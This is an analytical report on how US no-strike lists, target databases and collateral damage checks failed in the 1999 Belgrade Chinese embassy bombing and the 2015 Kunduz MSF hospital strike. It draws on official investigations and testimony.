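# How no-strike lists and targeting databases failed in the Belgrade embassy and Kunduz hospital strikes

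## What a no-strike list is and what happened in Belgrade and Kunduz

A no-strike list is a military force's record of places it may not attack, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship and embassies, and their locations. The laws of war already protect these places, but a planner looking at a satellite photograph or a gunner using a night sensor often cannot tell a hospital from any other large building without such a list. The United States had one in 1999 (officials then also spoke of a "no-hit list"), when one of its bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2015, when one of its gunships destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The list covered both kinds of building. According to the official accounts, nobody who took part in either strike knew what the building was.

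On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, a US B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the embassy in Belgrade. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that supplied the Yugoslav military. Three people died and about 20 were injured, according to news reports cited in *Cohen: Accidental Embassy Bombing Won't Halt Allied Force* (Garamone, 1999), an account of the Pentagon's briefing three days after the strike.

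In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an AC-130U gunship fired on the trauma hospital of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) in Kunduz, a city the Taliban had just overrun. The gunship, a large aircraft that circles its target and fires cannon from one side, was supporting US Special Forces and Afghan troops. The crew watched the building for 68 minutes and then fired 211 rounds in about half an hour, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). The intended target was an insurgent-held building about 400 metres away, according to CENTCOM (2016), the US command for the region. The investigators counted 30 dead and 37 wounded. Doctors Without Borders (2016) put the dead at 42, including 14 of its staff.

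### The list and the database behind it

The fullest public description of the US procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that applies to every US combatant command. It is dated 11 December 2015, ten weeks after the Kunduz strike, and replaced an edition of October 2012, so its details may differ from the rules in force that night. An earlier edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), cancelled a separate no-strike policy of 2007. All of these documents postdate the embassy strike. The current edition is classified, according to the trade publication Defense Daily.

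Under the 2015 text, the list belongs to the commander of a region, who approves it and should name a single coordinator to manage it. The entries are kept in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the US military's authoritative target database, which contains intelligence records of facilities and their locations. Analysts also develop targets from these records, so the database holds both targets and protected sites, distinguished by a five-digit function code. The code is 43410 for a hospital, 77810 for an embassy and 49610 for an ordinary school. To start a list for a country, an analyst queries the database for a core set of codes and saves the result, and the command then adds and removes entries. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps the records of diplomatic, religious, educational and humanitarian sites, and a centre within it keeps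 the medical ones.

A no-strike list can be no more accurate than the database behind it. If an embassy moves and nobody updates its entry, the database holds a stale record, one that was once correct but no longer matches the site. A query then returns the old address, and nothing in the database marks the new building as an embassy. Two months after the embassy strike, John Hamre, the US deputy secretary of defense, told Congress that the idea of a no-strike system was sound but conceded that it depended on databases the agencies had not kept adequately up to date (Hamre 1999, *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy*).

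The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide protected facilities into two categories by sensitivity. Category I has ten groups:

- diplomatic premises and other non-military property of foreign states
- religious, cultural and historical sites, including cemeteries
- property of intergovernmental and non-governmental organisations
- medical facilities, civilian and military
- schools, universities and nurseries
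- refugee camps
- prisons and prisoner-of-war camps
- plants whose destruction could release toxic material
- dams and dikes whose breach would flood civilian areas
- facilities that keep astronauts safe

Category II covers most other civilian sites: housing, meeting places such as stadiums and markets, public utilities, and food stores. The Belgrade embassy would fall into the first group of Category I, and the Kunduz hospital qualifies for Category I both as a medical facility and as the property of a non-governmental organisation. Fitting a category does not automatically put a building on the list, and even a Category I site may be left off if it also serves a military purpose.

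The no-strike list is easy to confuse with the restricted target list, which holds valid military targets that a commander may attack only under conditions, such as a ban on certain weapons. The instruction requires commands to keep the two lists separate.

### How a site gains and loses protection

Anyone who knows about a site can start the process of listing it. Aid organisations, embassies, allied forces and other US departments report its location to the command, by fax or telephone if necessary, and an analyst enters it as a nomination in MIDB. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a good nomination includes the site's name, its coordinates and how accurate they are, its perimeter and the number of people who work there. The office responsible for that type of facility then approves the entry, and DIA checks it for common errors: coordinates that point to the middle of the city instead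 of the building, two identification numbers for one site, a name attached to the wrong number, or a wrong function code. If a site is at risk, a command may list it before anyone has verified it.

The standard of accuracy is high on paper. A protected site must be located as precisely as a target, with corner points, and the instruction ranks the acceptable sources of coordinates in five tiers. According to the instruction, this precision matters because the software that estimates collateral damage uses the plotted positions of listed sites, so errors in the plots make the estimates wrong. Protected sites inside a military base need entries separate from the base's, and analysts must assume that such a building really is a school or a clinic until they have confirmed otherwise.

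A site loses protection when an enemy uses it for military purposes, for example by storing weapons in a school. Under the Geneva Conventions, a hospital used this way loses protection only after the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the warning has gone unheeded. When a site loses protection, an analyst creates a second record for it with a hostile function code, and the command moves the site from the no-strike list to the target list and notes the time and reason. Only the regional commander or a designated representative may move a site this way, unless a higher authority steps in.

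The two exceptions matter in situations like Kunduz. Forces may skip the paperwork when intelligence confirms that a site is in military use and time is short, or when troops are taking fire from the site. Both exceptions make sense, since a platoon under fire from a mosque can't be expected to wait for a database change. But both depend on someone judging, in the moment, which building the fire is coming from.

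### The collateral damage estimate

A second safeguard besides the list is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm a strike would do to civilians and protected sites near the target. Trained analysts usually produce it in an operations centre before the strike, and the commander who decides whether to strike weighs it against the expected military gain.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's method for estimating collateral damage has five levels. At level 1, the analyst draws a zone around the target wide enough to cover the effects of almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory. The analyst then identifies every protected object in the zone using the no-strike list and imagery, which should be no more than 90 days old. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise, the analyst moves up a level and narrows the zone by choosing a specific weapon, then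 a specific fuze or angle of attack. At level 5, the analyst estimates how many civilians the strike would kill or injure. If the estimate exceeds a set number, a higher authority decides whether to approve the strike.

The size of the zone allows for error, and it is worth seeing which errors. The total is

TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

where CE90 is the radius around the aim point within which 90 per cent of the munitions land, and TLE90 is the radius around the recorded coordinates within which the true target lies 90 per cent of the time. If each were 10 metres, the total would be about 14. Both terms describe scatter around the right building. Neither makes any allowance for an analyst who has picked the wrong building, or for a crew aiming at one 400 metres from the right one. The method takes the target's identity as its starting point, and an analyst who lacks that identification has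 to stop. In a footnote the Joint Chiefs add that most collateral damage incidents, going by reports from operations, result from misidentified targets.

So the estimate mainly protects people and buildings near the target. If someone mistakes a hospital for the target, the estimate can save it only if the list gives the hospital's correct location or an analyst recognises it on the imagery.

### Planned strikes and called-in strikes

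When forces check the no-strike list depends on how the strike came about. Belgrade was a planned strike, and Hamre described four stages for such strikes. First, the president and his advisers set out what the forces may attack and who must approve it. Staff at field headquarters or in Washington then compile a target folder on each target, recording what it is, where it is and why the forces may strike it. Other agencies are supposed to evaluate the folder. Next, senior officers and officials ask whether the target is legitimate, what damage the strike might do nearby, and whether a different hour or direction of attack would reduce that damage. Last, an aircrew carries out the order. The folder is now electronic, and the Joint Staff's targeting manual requires it to contain at least a minimal entry on collateral damage before the intelligence agencies vet it, as Popular Science's *The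 Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* reported.

In this process, people with access to the database check targets against the list at their desks, days or weeks before a strike. Officials told Garamone that if the planners in the Belgrade case had had the correct locations of both buildings, their routine checks would have brought up the no-strike list. They would then have looked for a way to hit the directorate without endangering the embassy, or perhaps dropped the mission. The check is over before the bomber takes off, and the crew has no particular reason to doubt the coordinates it receives.

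Kunduz was a called-in strike. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that Afghan forces made the first request and that the US Special Forces team on the ground supported it. That team included a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), the soldier who directs aircraft on behalf of the ground force commander. A called-in strike has no folder that has been reviewed for weeks. The JTAC gives the crew a requested location, as coordinates or a description, and the crew finds the place with its own sensors and points its guns at an aim point. When a satellite-guided bomb flies to the coordinates in a folder, the requested location and the aim point are normally the same, but with a gunship they can differ.

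The Joint Chiefs of Staff require targets to be checked against the latest no-strike list before any attack, explicitly including targets that come up during an operation. They also want the list passed down to every level of command. When time is short, however, a JTAC, a forward observer or the aircrew may make a less thorough "field" estimate, typically a spoken one, which the Joint Chiefs call a degraded mode with a greater risk. They don't require a formal estimate for direct-fire guns on aircraft, up to a calibre of 105 mm, because they consider the danger to lie in where the rounds fall rather than in the size of the explosion. Their examples include 40 mm and 105 mm cannon of the type that AC-130 gunships carry.

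Protection therefore depends mostly on the list, which has to reach people who are in the air or under fire. Staff can mark protected sites in the operation's plan and on its maps, a headquarters can check the location and radio the answer, or the crew can carry the list on board. When General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, ordered the investigation, he asked whether anyone had marked the hospital as a no-strike site in the operation's plan, in maps or in guidance systems. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan published his order with the report. The 2015 instruction requires commanders, attack controllers, weapons operators and analysts all to identify protected sites near a target, so each can assume that someone else has done it.

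### What a check against the list requires

A list-based check is any comparison, by a person or a machine, of a proposed strike with a no-strike list or target database. It takes six tasks, and different people do them, sometimes years apart.

1. Record the site, with the right function and the right coordinates, and correct the record when the site moves or changes use.
2. Locate the target, so that the coordinates or description really belong to the building that the planners or troops mean.
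3. Compare the target with the list, including the surroundings of the target.
4. Deliver the list to whoever has to make that comparison, in a form that works where they are.
5. Apply the list to the aim point, which may no longer be the place that somebody cleared earlier.
6. Stop the strike if the comparison gives a warning, which takes a person with the authority to do so and a working line to the crew.

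Most failures in this sequence are hard to notice. A comparison may find nothing because no hospital is near, but the result is the same if the hospital's record is stale or the coordinates describe a different building from the one being targeted. Only a missing list is easy to notice, and whether the strike then goes ahead depends on the default. A check fails closed if missing data block the strike, and fails open if the strike goes ahead anyway. US doctrine leans towards failing open where troops are in danger. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that even the estimate should not be the "sole justification to impede or delay fires" on a lawful target.

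The official US accounts place the two failures at different points in the targeting process. *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (Pickering, 1999), the explanation Pickering delivered to the Chinese government in June 1999, has separate headings for mistargeting, flawed databases and faulty checks. In *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy* (1999), Tenet likewise told Congress that the directorate's location was wrong and that the databases did not show where the embassy was. For Kunduz, CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms that the hospital was on the list at its correct location and that the crew had no ready access to the list during the strike. The Belgrade strike therefore involved failures in the first two tasks, recording the site and locating the target, while the Kunduz strike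 involved failures in the fourth and fifth, delivering the list and applying it to the aim point.

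## Locating a target and clearing it against the list: the Belgrade embassy

In March 1999, CIA officers began considering the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement as a target. They knew its address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, a modern district across the river from the old town. But a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates, so someone had to find the coordinates for that address.

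Pickering, Tenet and Hamre agree on nearly all the facts of what went wrong, but their accounts are hardly independent. Pickering's and Tenet's texts share whole sentences, and Hamre, who testified alongside Tenet to a House committee, left the details of the errors to Tenet. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that Beijing rejected the explanation. According to a rival account, the strike was deliberate.

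### From an address to a building

An intelligence officer in Washington worked from three maps: two commercial maps of Belgrade, from 1989 and 1996, and a 1997 map by the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), the US government's mapping service. None marked the directorate. According to *Oral Presentation by Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering on June 17* (Pickering, 1999), the 1989 map predated the embassy's move, and the 1996 map left the embassy out. The 1997 map showed the embassy at its former address in Old Belgrade and an unidentified building on the new site. The 1997 map also had no house numbers, officials told reporters at the Defense Department's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999).

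So the officer estimated the position of number 2 from house numbers on other streets. Three buildings on the map had known addresses: the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party, all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer drew parallel lines from them to the boulevard and assumed that the house numbers there matched those at the other end of each line.

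Tenet called the techniques "intersection" and "resection" in the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). Soldiers learn both methods for navigating on foot. In intersection, they take compass bearings on a distant object from two known positions and mark where the lines cross on the map. In resection, they take bearings on known landmarks to find their own position. Both methods rely on geometry, but the officer replaced the bearings with house numbers, which follow whatever scheme the city chose when it laid out the street.

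In an invented example, East Street and West Street run parallel from south to north, a mile apart, and the officer wants to find 12 West Street. Three buildings on East Street have known addresses. Number 6 is 200 metres from the southern end, number 10 is at 400 metres and number 18 is at 800. Even numbers therefore go up by two every 100 metres, so number 12 should be at 500. The officer draws a line straight across from the 500-metre mark on East Street and marks the building where it meets West Street.

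| How West Street is really numbered | Where number 12 stands | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly like East Street | 500 m | none |
| From the south, but with bigger plots, so that even numbers come every 160 m | 800 m | 300 m |
| From the north, on a street 1,200 m long | 700 m | 200 m |
| From the south, but the first 400 m of the road has another name, and the numbers start again where the name changes | 900 m | 400 m |
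| Like East Street, but with even numbers on the opposite side | 500 m, across the road | the width of the road |

The officer marks the same building in every row because the map doesn't show which row is true. The method is misleading because the three known buildings fit one formula perfectly. A tenth building on East Street would fit it too, but all of these buildings are evidence only about East Street. A single known address on West Street would have been more useful than any number of addresses on East Street.

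Pickering said the officer's calculation assumed that parallel streets share a numbering system, that odd and even numbers stay on the same sides, and that the numbering continues where a street changes its name. "A number of these assumptions were wrong," he said, without specifying which. The building the officer picked was on a small side street, about 300 metres from the directorate.

The officials at the May briefing insisted that the target had not rested on a single source, but when reporters pressed them, they cited several sources only for the street address. One official described the mistake as applying the right address to the wrong building, though he would say only that the address was "probably" right. Finding the building from the address depended on one officer using one method, which by Pickering's account nobody used for any other target.

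Nothing in the resulting coordinates showed how rough that method was, because an estimate written as coordinates for one building looks just like a surveyed position. According to Pickering, the coordinates described the embassy building accurately enough for five 2,000-pound bombs to strike it without hitting any other building nearby. If the officer had instead given the target's location as a circle several hundred metres wide, a reviewer would have seen the problem at once.

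### Why the reviews passed it

The CIA reviewed the nomination at three meetings. According to the CIA statement, nobody at these meetings presented or asked about the method used to locate the target, and the location "took on the mantle of fact". The resulting target folder contained no caution about the location. Reviewers at the US European Command, which ran the American part of the campaign, and on the Joint Staff at the Pentagon took this to mean that the location was sound.

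It isn't clear that the officer ever claimed more certainty than the method allowed. In October 1999, a CIA board deciding on penalties sent the agency's inspector general a list of questions that his report on the bombing had left open. In the CIA's *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing (1999-5812-IG)* (1999), the board asks whether one person (the names are blacked out) had conveyed any uncertainty about the location to another, what instructions the other had given about it, and how such work was normally reviewed. Five months after the strike, the CIA had still not settled whether somebody had voiced the uncertainty and a colleague had failed to act on it, or whether nobody had voiced it at all, and the released copy contains no answers to the board's questions.

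Part of the trouble was that the CIA had never before proposed and assembled a target folder entirely on its own. It normally advised the military on which kinds of target mattered. Tenet conceded that the officers had no written procedures to follow and little guidance from senior managers. *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*, by the media watchdog FAIR, summarises the newspaper's April 2000 investigation. According to that summary, the nomination came from the CIA's Counter-Proliferation Division, a small office that followed the spread of missiles and of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. An analyst there downloaded a targeting form from a secure Pentagon computer, filled it in and sent it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the form made the proposal look more advanced than it was. These details deserve some caution, because FAIR was summarising another outlet's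 unnamed sources and had pressed American newspapers to look into the claim that the strike was deliberate, but they fit Tenet's description of an office without procedures.

The later reviews did not include a check of the target's location. At the May briefing, a reporter asked whether anyone had gone back to check that the coordinates belonged to the address. An official replied that, in retrospect, there should have been such a step, but that the discussion had been about whether the directorate was an appropriate target and what else a strike might damage. Hamre said that the senior officers who approved targets did not normally question the "mechanical aspects" of siting, because they assumed that somebody had already located the target properly. He believed that they would have questioned this one if they had seen the method in the folder. That is a guess about people who never saw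 the information, but it seems reasonable. An official who did learn of the method told the Times that targeting on such a basis was "incomprehensible".

Other agencies should have evaluated the folder, but nobody outside the Defense Department examined it after the European Command submitted it for approval. Pickering called that a mistake. Only one intelligence officer questioned the location, and the officer's doubts never reached a commander in time. One reason Pickering gave for the lack of questions was that the procedures had produced so many correct locations before.

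More reviewers would not necessarily have caught the error. Analysts on the CIA's Balkan Task Force had followed an electronic discussion about targeting the directorate. According to the CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999), they did not take part and had no special knowledge that would have let them correct the error. People who had been to the Chinese embassy could have corrected it, but nobody asked them.

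Reviewers also studied satellite photographs. Hamre said that a refinery or a railway switching yard is easy to recognise in a photograph, but an office building in a city is not. The officials at the briefing described a fenced site with a block of five or six storeys and a lower, warehouse-like building attached. They said this was compatible with the headquarters of a supply agency, and that an imagery analyst would have found that the building's outline matched the map. But a matching outline only confirms that the map shows the building's shape accurately, not who works inside. According to FAIR, a senior intelligence official told the Times that any imagery expert should have seen that the building looked nothing like a warehouse or a Serbian government building. Both this official and those at the briefing were unnamed, and the briefing officials were speaking three days after the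 strike on behalf of the agencies responsible. At the least, the photographs showed no flag or seal that would have identified the embassy, and the reviewers were not looking for one.

### How the list check came back clean

Once analysts had the coordinates, they ran the check that should have prevented the embassy strike. According to the Defense Department briefing, they compared the coordinates with several databases of targets and no-strike sites to see what was nearby, then studied imagery of the surrounding area as a second check. They found places that the planners did not want to hit, noted their locations, and concluded that an accurate strike would not endanger them.

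The embassy was not among them. Every database that included it listed the address it had left in 1996, some four miles away. A week after the strike, the CIA (1999) told its staff in a message that the databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency, NIMA and the European Command lacked the correct location.

Three organisations had the same wrong answer mostly because of copying between databases. Pickering told the Chinese government that the US had not built its target databases and its "no-hit" database independently of one another, so the old address had passed from one to the next. An analyst who consulted all of them was reading one record several times. Checking more databases made the search look more thorough but added almost nothing to the chance of finding the embassy.

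The European Command's review of the location had a similar flaw. According to the Los Angeles Times, mapping experts supplied the coordinates from the officer's pencil mark on the map. A NIMA analyst entered the position in a database, and the same coordinates went onto the target's data sheet. The command then compared the data sheet with the database and found that they matched. This kind of comparison can catch a mistyped digit but not a wrong building, because both sets of coordinates came from the same mark. Pickering and Tenet both called the process circular.

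This also explains an apparent contradiction at the May briefing, where one official conceded that nobody had gone back to the address and another said that reviewers check both the coordinates and the no-strike list. Both were probably right, because the reviewers had checked the coordinates but had not compared them with the address or any other source.

### No site on record, and no site

No embassy appeared in the results, and the reviewers took this as proof that there was none nearby. According to the CIA statement, they did so because of a "mistaken assumption" that everything in the databases was accurate, so the question of damage to the embassy never came up.

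The assumption was easy to make. Officials at the briefing said that cross-checks "regularly" led planners to drop targets, and on other occasions to move an aim point or change the method of attack. In this case, too, the search had returned some protected sites, which made the result look complete. The databases also held an outdated record of the Chinese embassy. If they had held no record of it at all, someone might have wondered where it was, since China obviously had an embassy in Belgrade.

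The wrong address misled people even after the bombing. When an official at the briefing heard that the Chinese embassy had been hit, he went over that night's targets and assumed that the strike on the defence ministry in Old Belgrade was responsible, because the ministry was the nearest target to the embassy's location in the database. A reporter at the same briefing joked that the old Chinese embassy was now probably the safest place in Belgrade, and an outdated record does continue to protect the old building, whoever has moved in.

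The 1997 map offered one clue that the area had not been fully surveyed. It showed an unidentified building on the embassy's new site, where a 1992 edition had shown none. A cautious planner could have treated such a building in a capital city as a reason to find out more, but by then the officer took it to be the directorate's headquarters. Once the folder described it that way, the reviewers considered it identified, and only its surroundings remained to be checked against the list.

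When reporters asked why the US had not simply contacted the Chinese, an official answered that it could have done so if anyone had suspected that the embassy was nearby. Pickering gave the same explanation for why nobody had tried to verify the embassy's position. But the list was supposed to raise that suspicion. Staff would therefore verify an embassy's address only if the database already placed it close to the target, which is when the address is least likely to be badly out of date.

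### Where the right address was

According to Pickering, the embassy's address was in the Belgrade phone book and on the diplomatic list, the official register of foreign missions. Many American and other NATO diplomats must have visited the building, he added, and some employees of the CIA and the Defense Department knew where it was. Investigators also found a 1997 intelligence report that gave the correct address, but it was about something else, and nobody had copied the address into a database.

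Correct maps also existed. According to The Independent's *Chinese Embassy Attack Was CIA Error* (1999), Tenet said that some had turned up at the CIA after the strike. Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* reported that one was a promotional item from a Belgrade bank. This is less damning than it sounds, because other maps, including some that the Yugoslav government produced after the move, still showed the embassy at its old site. An analyst who compared the maps would have found that they disagreed and would have had to call someone who knew the city. Even so, that disagreement would have been more useful than the databases' agreement on wrong information.

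This information was hard to find, even for people looking for it. Three days after the strike, officials had searched computer files of messages and found no report of the embassy's move, and they said the CIA had not found the new location in its own materials. The 1997 report surfaced only later. Since investigators looking specifically for the embassy had missed it, an analyst thinking about a procurement agency had no realistic chance of finding it. The address could help a targeting review only if someone had already entered it in the database.

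At the briefing, a reporter asked who was responsible for reporting that an embassy had moved. "Anybody," the official replied. Diplomats, civilian intelligence officers or the military could all have reported the move, but nobody did. Although the US had a working embassy in Belgrade until mid-March 1999, its diplomats had little reason to think that a change of address two or three years earlier would interest a targeting analyst in Washington.

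The more general reason Tenet gave Congress was that the agencies had built their databases "to catalog targets not non-targets". Analysts put military sites first because those sites threatened American forces, and they gave little attention to embassies other than the US's own, whose details they needed in case of an evacuation. Errors in embassy records are also harder to notice. Pilots and planners are likely to discover that a radar station's record is wrong because the radar is still there after the raid, but an error in an embassy's record can go unnoticed for years, possibly until the embassy is bombed.

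Tenet also acknowledged that maintaining databases was often the first activity managers cut when money was short, and that the people who did it found it unrewarding and unappreciated. Officials at the May briefing had spoken of budget cuts, but Tenet thought the deeper problem was how the agencies used the resources they had, since they had moved people from basic record-keeping to current operations for too long. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reported that two months before the strike he had already signed a secret strategy document calling for "accurate and current databases" instead of a rush to update them once a crisis had begun.

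The officials differ somewhat on which failure mattered most. Pickering said that what went wrong was "first and foremost" the method of locating the directorate. A month later Tenet called the databases the "critical linchpin", since a correct entry for the embassy would have exposed the officer's error. They can both be right, since the bad method is enough to explain why the bomber attacked the wrong building, and the bad databases explain why nobody noticed that it was an embassy. If the officer's lines had led to an unprotected building, only the first failure would have mattered, because a no-strike list can expose a mislocated target only when the wrong building is on the list or should be. An official at the briefing said that the US would not have struck the building if anyone had identified it as, say, a furniture factory. That may be true, but the list would have been little help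 in identifying it, since an ordinary factory falls into none of the usual protected categories.

### What one error in 900 shows

Hamre gave the committee figures to put the strike in proportion. NATO had flown more than 9,300 strike sorties, dropped or fired over 24,000 bombs and missiles, and attacked over 900 targets. The Pentagon knew of 30 cases of unintended damage, which he broke down as follows:

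| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The weapon hit the intended target, but civilians died there | 10 |
| Human error that identified the wrong target | 3 |
| Mechanical failure | 2 |
| Human error or mechanical failure, not yet determined | 14 |
| Target sited in the wrong building (the embassy) | 1 |

To his knowledge, the embassy was the only target misidentified while its folder was being developed, so the system for locating targets had worked "for 99.9 percent of the targets", which is consistent with one error in 900.

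The figure is good evidence that siting errors were not routine. If analysts had been placing one target in twenty in the wrong building, around 45 strikes would have gone astray, and the Pentagon could hardly have overlooked them all. But the figure does not establish the error rate precisely. If the 900 targets are treated as independent trials of a single procedure, one failure is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 35,000 and 1 in 160, on the usual 95 per cent interval. In addition, 14 of the 30 cases were still unexplained when Hamre spoke. If all 14 had been siting errors, which is unlikely, the rate would have been 15 in 900, or one in 60.

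The Pentagon's tally also leaves out errors that nobody reported. The Pentagon could not miss the embassy strike, because China protested within hours, but a bomb on an empty office block that an analyst had mistaken for another might well have been recorded as a success. According to Time, the Pentagon said that civilians had died at only 30 targets. Human Rights Watch (2000), which investigated civilian deaths across the country, counted 90 such incidents and some 500 dead. It included deaths from all causes, and most of the additional cases may have had nothing to do with mislocated targets, but they do suggest that the official number reflected only what the Pentagon had noticed.

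The denominator is a bigger problem, because most of the 900 targets did not go through the process that failed. The Independent reported that the embassy strike came from the only target the CIA nominated in the campaign. The officer located that target by a method nobody used for the others. Correctly identifying a railway yard that a photo interpreter recognised at a glance is not evidence of how reliably street addresses can be converted into coordinates. The CIA's process failed in its only attempt. One attempt is far too few to estimate a failure rate, but that result is more relevant to anyone deciding whether to trust a second folder made the same way.

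The 99.9 per cent figure means even less for the no-strike list, which makes a difference only when a proposed strike would hit or endanger a protected site. Successful raids on correctly located barracks and bridges, with no hospital or embassy nearby, would have gone just as well with an empty list, so they don't show whether its entries for embassies were accurate. To judge the list, one would need to know how often a proposed strike came close to a protected site, and in how many of those cases the list gave a warning. The officials said that cross-checks regularly removed targets, so there were successes as well as the known failure at the embassy, but they gave no number.

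Berwald (2025), in *Discourses of Sociotechnical Error and Accuracy in U.S. and PRC News Media*, argues that by treating the embassy strike as an anomalous error, American news coverage made the rest of the bombing look unproblematic, although NATO was deliberately striking bridges, power stations and a television station. This criticism is only partly fair to Hamre's count, because ten of his 30 cases are ones in which civilians died at a target that NATO meant to hit. But a count of "unintended damage" excludes the damage that planners intended, so a low count cannot show that they chose the right targets.

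Despite the success rate, Hamre concluded that the no-strike system was sound in concept but failed because of its data. He was right about the stale record, since a correct entry for the embassy would very probably have stopped the strike. But he understated the flaws in the design. The copied databases and the circular comparison were faults in how the agencies had arranged the checks, and newer data would not have fixed either. Hamre's system also needs current databases, but according to the CIA statement Tenet gave at the same hearing, it is "impossible" to keep them current for cities around the world.

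An official at the May briefing had already said that the agencies did not have to update their records for the whole world at once, because as they picked targets they could revalidate the records "in the exact areas of those targets". For the embassy, that would have meant asking what each building in one neighbourhood of New Belgrade was and what that identification was based on.

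## Getting the list to the crew and applying it to the aim point: the Kunduz hospital

The Kunduz trauma centre had been on Central Command's no-strike list since 28 October 2014, almost a year before the strike, and another military server had shown the building as a hospital since 2012. The entry, "KONDOZ HOSPITAL (KONDOZ) SPINZAR", left out MSF's name but gave the correct location, so anyone who looked up the building's coordinates would have found a hospital.

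The evidence is also better than for Belgrade. The investigation report that U.S. Forces-Afghanistan published draws on the gunship's recordings and includes much of what the crew said, including their doubts. But it is the US military's account of its own strike, and redactions hide many times and nearly all names.

### Thirty-five people with the coordinates

On 29 September 2015, the day after the Taliban took the city, MSF sent the headquarters of NATO's mission in Afghanistan the names and coordinates of its four sites in Kunduz. A UN aid official e-mailed the same details to the headquarters' operations centre. Officers forwarded them to one another, and somebody at every level of command knew or should have known where the hospital was. The investigators counted at least 35 people who received its coordinates by e-mail before the strike.

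All this forwarding did not change the no-strike list. MSF's three other sites were added only on 23 October, almost three weeks after the strike. The hospital was listed correctly because someone had entered it the year before. A clinic that opened in the summer of 2015 would probably not have been on the list, even if many officers had received its location by email.

U.S. Forces-Afghanistan examined two plans for retaking the city, dated 29 and 30 September, and nobody had considered the no-strike list for either one. Both plans had gone through staff and legal review. The approval procedure didn't require considering the list, although the first plan fell into a category whose definition mentions risk to a no-strike site. That plan also named another hospital, the provincial one, as a building to secure and hold. It was a set of presentation slides for a 24-hour mission. By the night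 of the strike the operation was in its fourth day, and no plan covered that night specifically.

None of the US soldiers had been in Kunduz city before, and they had started out with a single 1:50,000 map of it, on which two buildings 400 metres apart are less than a centimetre apart. Their commander was directing the battle from the provincial police compound and had brought no information about protected sites with him. He acknowledged that somebody at headquarters might have given him the hospital's coordinates during the fighting, and the investigators found that headquarters had told him by voice where the MSF sites were.

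### How the gunship left without the list

Taliban fighters attacked the police compound repeatedly on 2 October, and the aircraft supporting the Americans ran out of ammunition. Commanders therefore launched the AC-130U 69 minutes early. The crew missed its briefing and took off with the US troops' position, call sign and radio frequency. The crew had no current maps of the area and no chart of no-strike sites, and the aircraft's guidance systems held no such data for Kunduz. The fire control officer worked from the previous day's mission data.

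The early launch only partly explains why the crew lacked the no-strike data. On 1 October, the special operations air headquarters responsible for the gunship had received data that included the hospital. Its staff had at least all of the next day to print the data or load it onto an aircraft.

At 6:47 p.m. on 2 October, an officer at the air headquarters e-mailed updated files to the gunship's electronic warfare officer, and one of them showed the hospital. At 9:09 p.m. a communications system on the aircraft failed, and the crew could no longer send or receive e-mail. CENTCOM's press release fairly listed equipment failures among the causes of the strike, but the message had already gone undelivered for two hours and 22 minutes when the system failed. An investigator later examined the electronic warfare officer's computer and found from the time stamp that the e-mail had arrived on the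 afternoon of 4 October.

Nobody at the air headquarters made sure the crew had the file. The voice radio still worked, and the crew sent five situation reports over it that night. An officer could have read out the hospital's coordinates in a few seconds, or relayed them through another aircraft. The investigators thought the crew should have called and asked for the list, since it knew it had missed the briefing. At least one crew member had watched the compound on an earlier mission without learning that it was a hospital.

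Air Force doctrine did not specify which documents a gunship needed before launch, so a missing no-strike list did not stop the aircraft from taking off. Launching without the list was defensible, since soldiers under attack had run out of air support. But the crew then watched the hospital for more than an hour, with plenty of fuel after a recent refuelling. A better rule would have let the aircraft take off without the list but required someone to check the target against it before the crew fired on a building.

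The headquarters also relied mainly on the broken system to follow the gunship's activity in real time. Its failure therefore kept the list from reaching the crew and prevented the staff who had the list from seeing the building. The investigators were reasonably certain that a staff officer with the same view as the crew could have recognised the hospital. Another safeguard was missing because the soldiers in the police compound had enough batteries to power their radios but not the receiver that would apparently have shown them the aircraft's view.

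### From the right coordinates to the wrong compound

Afghan special forces planned to clear a compound belonging to the National Directorate of Security, the Afghan intelligence agency, that night. They gave its grid reference to the American commander, and his JTAC radioed it to the gunship. The navigator read it back correctly. The JTAC did not tell the crew that neither he nor the commander could see the compound, or that they depended on the Afghans for its location and description.

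Four places matter in what followed:

| Place | Part in the strike | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Police compound | Base of the US and Afghan troops | Starting point for the distances below |
| Intelligence compound | Requested location | 506 m to the southwest |
| Open field | Where the gunship's camera first pointed | 329 m west of the intelligence compound |
| MSF hospital | Aim point | 928 m southwest of the police compound |

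The bearings in the report put the hospital about 440 metres from the intelligence compound, a distance official summaries round to 400. From the police compound, the directions to the two sites differed by only 11 degrees, so "southwest of us" would have described both.

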